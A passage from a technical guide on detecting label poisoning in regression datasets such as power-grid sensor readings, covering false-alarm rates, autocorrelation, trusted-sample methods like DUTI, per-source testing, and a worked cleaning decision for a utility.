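| Stability | 3.2%, +4.7% | 0%, 0% | 75.9%, +4.2% |
| DERMS | 4.3%, −11.6% | 7.4%, −9.1% | 75.9%, −0.1% |
| Appliances | 1.0%, +2.1% | 3.8%, +6.2% | 75.9%, +9.7% |
| Power plant | 0.3%, +0.3% | 0%, 0% | 75.9%, +1.8% |

Sever's default setting fixes the share of samples it flags in advance, so the number flagged can't show whether a dataset is poisoned. The rate at which the new method flagged clean samples differed more than tenfold between datasets, so a defender can't rely on a rate measured on someone else's data. If the method flagged 500 of 10,000 samples in a dataset like DERMS, that would be only slightly more than the 430 we would expect it to flag without any poison.

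However, false alarms don't simply add to the true ones. When a tenth of the DERMS labels were too high by 2, the new method flagged almost no clean samples, because its averaged score favours the most extreme errors. So the defender should compare the size of the errors as well as the number of flags.

The best data for this check are records from the same devices from before an attacker could have reached them. If there are none, the defender can simulate clean data by adding residuals, drawn at random from the kept samples, to the cleaned model's predictions. Any samples the defence flags in this simulated set are false alarms. Real clean data will usually produce more false alarms, because the simulation leaves out everything the model fails to describe. The defender can also plant known poison in the same set to measure recall on that attack.

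### When the model leaves something out

Suppose a model predicts a home's hourly electricity use from the weather, without knowing whether anyone is at home. Visitors come in the morning, and the house is empty in the afternoon. The residuals over eight hours, in hundreds of watts, are

2, 3, 2, 1, −1, −2, −3, −2

Each residual resembles the one before it, a pattern called autocorrelation. To measure it, multiply each residual by the next, add up the products and divide by the sum of the squared residuals. This gives 27/36 = 0.75. If the same eight numbers came in the order 2, −2, −1, 3, 1, −3, −2, 2, the result would be −0.08, as expected from unrelated errors. The calculation only works if the samples are still in time order.

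Lin and colleagues measured autocorrelation for gaps of up to 50 samples and found it in DERMS and Appliances but not in the other two datasets. A related paper, *Defense against Joint Poisoning and Evasion Attacks* (ul Abdeen, Al-Tawaha and colleagues, 2025), describes a model of a DERMS controller that predicts each power command from the current active and reactive demand and the inverter's maximum output. A command to a battery may also depend on how much the battery charged in earlier hours, which these inputs don't include.

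Autocorrelation helps explain why a less accurate division can give a better test MSE, as iTRIM's did on DERMS under the Flip attack. Suppose a model that predicts a constant is trained on 100 clean hourly labels, of which 90 are 0 and the other ten, from consecutive hours of a heat wave, are 3. The ten errors share a cause and are all positive, so they raise the constant to 0.3, whereas independent errors would vary in sign and largely cancel. A defence that wrongly discards the heat wave returns the constant to 0.

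| New cases | Squared error, all data | Squared error, heat wave discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hours | 0.09 | 0 |
| Heat-wave hours | 7.29 | 9 |

The cleaned model has the lower test MSE whenever heat waves make up less than 5% of the test set, although its error during heat waves is always higher. A defence can therefore lower test MSE by deleting rare but real cases, which may be the ones a grid operator most needs to predict. A defender should measure the error separately for conditions such as hot days, and check when the flagged samples occurred.

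Lin and colleagues explain the DERMS result with the Gauss–Markov theorem, by which least squares is the best linear unbiased method only if the errors are uncorrelated. But the theorem doesn't imply that discarding samples helps. When noise corrupted half of the DERMS labels in their own tests, Huber regression discarded no samples and had a test MSE 9% below the oracle's. Limiting the influence of large errors seems to be enough here, and safer, because it keeps the rare cases in the data.

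Adding the missing variable would be even better. Lin and colleagues propose extending their method to autoregressive models, which use earlier labels as features. A poisoned label would then also corrupt the features of later samples.

A defender aims to predict future cases, so they should train on earlier data and test on later data. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues instead split their data at random because, with a split by date, they couldn't have separated the damage done by the attack from natural change over time.

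### Finding the smallest correction that satisfies trusted samples

Autocorrelation doesn't prove that flagged samples are innocent, because a compromised sensor also produces long runs of similar errors. Trusted samples can help to tell the two apart. Zhang, Zhu and Wright (2018), in *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items*, use them to search for the poison directly. Their method, DUTI, looks for the smallest changes to the training labels that would make the trained model predict the trusted labels correctly. For regression, it minimises

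(c/m) Σ (trusted label − prediction)² + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ + δᵢ − prediction)² + (γ/n) Σ |δᵢ|

The first sum runs over the m trusted samples and the other two over the n training samples. δᵢ is the proposed change to label i, and the predictions come from a model trained on the changed labels. The weight c, set to 100 in the experiments, reflects confidence in the trusted samples. The last term penalizes every change in proportion to its size, which keeps most of the changes at exactly zero, and DUTI flags the samples whose changes are not zero.

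In the eight-label example, suppose the defender has one trusted sample with the label 0. The fitted constant is 0.5, so the labels have to fall by a total of 4 to bring it to 0. Lowering all eight labels by 0.5 gives the same value for the last term as lowering the two 2s to 0. The middle term differs because the first option leaves squared residuals that add up to 6, and the second leaves none. DUTI's objective is therefore lower when the 2s are corrected.

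DUTI doesn't need a poison ratio. It starts from the largest γ at which any label changes, then halves it repeatedly. After each halving it adds newly flagged samples to a list, and it stops when the list is longer than the defender is willing to inspect. With kernel ridge regression, every prediction is a weighted sum of the labels, so the problem has a single best solution and the search can't get stuck at a worse one.

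Zhang, Zhu and Wright tested this on 100 noisy samples from a sine curve with two peaks. They inverted the second peak, which made 24 labels wrong, and placed three trusted samples near one side of it. DUTI's first 25 flags covered the whole peak. Two simpler methods, one flagging the samples nearest to the trusted ones and the other flagging those with the most influence on them, missed half of the wrong labels. Ranking by residuals is difficult here because a flexible curve can follow the inverted peak and leave small errors there.

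DUTI assumes that any disagreement with a trusted sample comes from a wrong label. Zhang, Zhu and Wright show three cases where this is false: the model is too simple, it is so flexible that it fits noise, or the trusted samples lie where there is little training data. In these cases, DUTI flags only correct labels. Trusted samples also don't help if they lie where the poisoned model is right. The program took minutes per step on large datasets and could handle only a few thousand training samples.

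The position of the trusted samples can matter more than their number. *Provable Training Set Debugging for Linear Regression* (Zhang, Zhu and Loh, 2020) shows theoretically, for one simple arrangement of the data, that trusted samples help only if they vary in the same directions as the poisoned ones. For example, trusted readings from summer afternoons are of little use for checking suspect readings from cold nights.

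The same paper gives conditions under which a defender could list the wrong labels exactly. Each wrong label has to be off by more than the largest ordinary error, which for n samples with normally distributed errors of standard deviation σ is at most about σ√(2 ln 2n) on average. For 8,000 samples, this bound is 4.4 standard deviations. On the Stability data, where the typical error is 0.067, a defender could not list the wrong labels exactly if the attacker moved them by less than about 0.3.

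### What 10, 100 or 1,000 trusted samples can show

The defender can also use trusted samples to measure the finished model's error, provided that the model wasn't trained on them. The table assumes normally distributed errors. Its last column is for a different use, in which the defender inspects a random selection of the samples that the defence kept and finds no poison.

| Samples | Measured MSE divided by true MSE, 95% range | Highest poison share still plausible if inspection finds none |
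|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 to 2.05 | 26% |
| 100 | 0.74 to 1.30 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.91 to 1.09 | 0.3% |

Ten trusted samples are enough to notice that every prediction is too high by 0.4, but not to show that cleaning lowered the MSE by a tenth. Comparing two models on the same trusted samples is more precise than measuring each separately, because a sample that is hard to predict usually raises the error of both.

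Random inspection can estimate precision and recall directly. Suppose a defence flags 400 of 8,000 samples. The defender inspects 50 of the flagged samples and finds that 40 are poisoned, so precision is about 80% and the defence has caught about 320 poisoned samples. The defender then inspects 200 of the 7,600 kept samples and finds two poisoned, which suggests that about 76 remain and that recall is about 81%. The recall estimate is weak because it relies on only two finds. The number remaining could be anywhere from about 9 to 270, which puts recall between 54% and 97%.

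All of this depends on reliable inspection. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026), a study of poisoned images, cites tests by Zeng and colleagues in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the poisoned images whose labels were intact. In the same tests, five defences that rely on a trusted set failed when less than 1% of that set was poisoned. A false meter reading can look as ordinary as a poisoned image, so the defender should check readings against an independent instrument or a paper record.

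A single bad trusted sample can also ruin a measurement. On the Stability data, if one of ten trusted samples has an error of 1, it adds 0.1 to an MSE that would otherwise be about 0.0045. Looking at the individual errors, or at their median, guards against this.

When inspection confirms that a sample is poisoned, the sample is worth keeping for reference. Han and colleagues compare each unchecked image with verified poisoned and clean images. On a standard image collection, their method found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images in attacks on a single target image, and discarded less than 2% of the training data. Ul Abdeen and colleagues set an alarm threshold for power commands. They had 1,000 unchecked records, 10% or 30% of them poisoned, and 200 that experts had checked, a fifth of them attacks. They used the checked records to choose both the threshold and the point at which a Huber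 penalty switches from squared to linear. Their alarm was generally more accurate than one based on ordinary least squares, especially when 30% of the unchecked records were poisoned.

### Testing one source at a time

Finding a compromised source is more useful than finding its individual samples, because the defender can then also block the source's future data. *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, 2017) groups the training data by device, account or contributor. For each group, it trains one model with the group's data and one without, and removes the group if the second model does better on trusted samples. This takes one comparison per group instead of one per sample, and makes the combined effect of many slightly harmful samples visible.

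Without trusted samples, the method sets aside half of each group's data for evaluation. When it tests a group, it leaves that group's data out of the evaluation so that they can't count in the group's favour. In one simulated example, removing a poisoned source lowered the measured accuracy from 82% to 78% when the source's own data stayed in the evaluation. When those data were left out of the evaluation, removing the source raised the measured accuracy from 82% to 93%.

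The experiments used only classifiers, and applying the same method to regression without trusted samples can fail badly. Suppose meters A, B and C each supply two labels of 0, meter D supplies two labels of 2, and the model is a constant. The table gives the MSE on the other meters' evaluation data.

| Meter tested | MSE with the meter | MSE without it | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B or C | 0.917 | 0.889 | 0.028 |
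| D | 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 |

Removing any meter, even a clean one, improves the fit to the remaining ones. The published procedure removes a group as soon as the model does better without it. If it tests the meters in alphabetical order, it removes A, then B, then C, and keeps only the poisoned meter, D. Accuracy is less sensitive to this problem, because a small shift often changes no classification. For regression, the defender should test every group before removing any, remove the one whose removal improves the fit most, and then repeat the process. In this example, the defender removes D first, and no further removal helps.

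*Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments*, by Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, describes a later version that adds a threshold. The method measures how much the results change when a trusted group is left out, repeats this 20 times, and flags any group whose removal improves the results by more than the average change plus one standard deviation. This threshold is low enough that, if the changes are normally distributed, about 16% of clean groups will exceed it, or 160 of 1,000 meters.

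With two of twelve devices compromised, the original method needed at least 120 trusted samples to do better than no defence, and about 280 for near-perfect detection. The later version still helped with 70% of the devices compromised when it had 300 trusted samples, but without any it stopped helping once 25% were compromised. The method can also lower accuracy, which fell from 85.8% to 83.4% in one test with 50 samples per device and a tenth of the devices compromised.

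Two compromised devices can protect each other. In another simulation, removing the first device's poison lowered the measured accuracy from 89% to 78%, because the second device had placed its samples where only the poisoned model would classify them correctly. Baracaldo and colleagues recommend rechecking every device after each removal, which can multiply the computing time by as much as the number of devices.

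The method also relies on records of origin that nobody can forge, such as readings that each sensor signs with its own hardware. Even these records don't guarantee unpoisoned data. Baracaldo and colleagues describe a factory that releases a pollutant beside an intact sensor on days when the city's air is clean, so that the model learns the pollutant is harmless.

### A worked decision

Suppose a utility has 10,000 hourly readings, 500 from each of 20 sensors, with labels scaled to the range 0 to 1. It also has 400 trusted readings from a sealed instrument and reserves half of them for a final test.

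1. **Range checks.** The analyst looks for impossible values, repeated records and labels at the exact ends of the range. This turns up 30 impossible values, scattered over many sensors.
2. **Division.** A defence flags 600 of the remaining 9,970 readings, or 6%. On readings from the year before the sensors went online, it flagged 2%, so about 200 of the 600 are probably false alarms.
3. **Fits with and without the flagged readings.** On 200 trusted readings, the MSE is 0.0080 with the flagged readings and 0.0055 without them. The difference in squared error has a standard deviation of 0.010 from one trusted reading to the next, so the average difference of 0.0025 has a standard error of 0.010/√200 = 0.0007. Chance is an unlikely explanation. If the two models had made nearly the same predictions everywhere, the flagged readings would hardly matter for forecasting, and the utility could keep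 them.
4. **Inspection by source.** Sensors 7 and 12 account for 400 of the flags. The other 18 have about 11 each, or 2.2% of their readings, which matches the false-alarm rate from the earlier year. A technician finds that sensors 7 and 12 both read too high. Of the other 200 flagged readings, 130 come from three hot afternoons when all 18 sensors rose together.

| Readings | Evidence | Decision |
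|---|---|---|
| 30 impossible values | Outside the physical range | Discard |
| All readings from sensors 7 and 12 | 40% flagged, and both sensors failed inspection | Discard |
| 130 from hot afternoons | Independent sensors agree | Keep |
| 70 isolated readings | No explanation yet | Quarantine |

After the analyst checks that other sensors cover the same conditions, the utility also discards the unflagged readings from sensors 7 and 12, because the defence could have missed milder changes. If the technician couldn't reach the two sensors, it would be better to quarantine their readings, storing them but leaving them out of training. If the fault is in the firmware, the utility should also quarantine readings from any other sensor that runs the same version, however few flags it has.

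The analyst then retrains the model on the kept readings and tests it on the 200 reserved trusted readings, reporting the results for hot afternoons separately. If the new model does no better in this test than the one trained on all the readings, the improvement in step 3 was probably due to chance, and the utility has no evidence that the cleaning helped.
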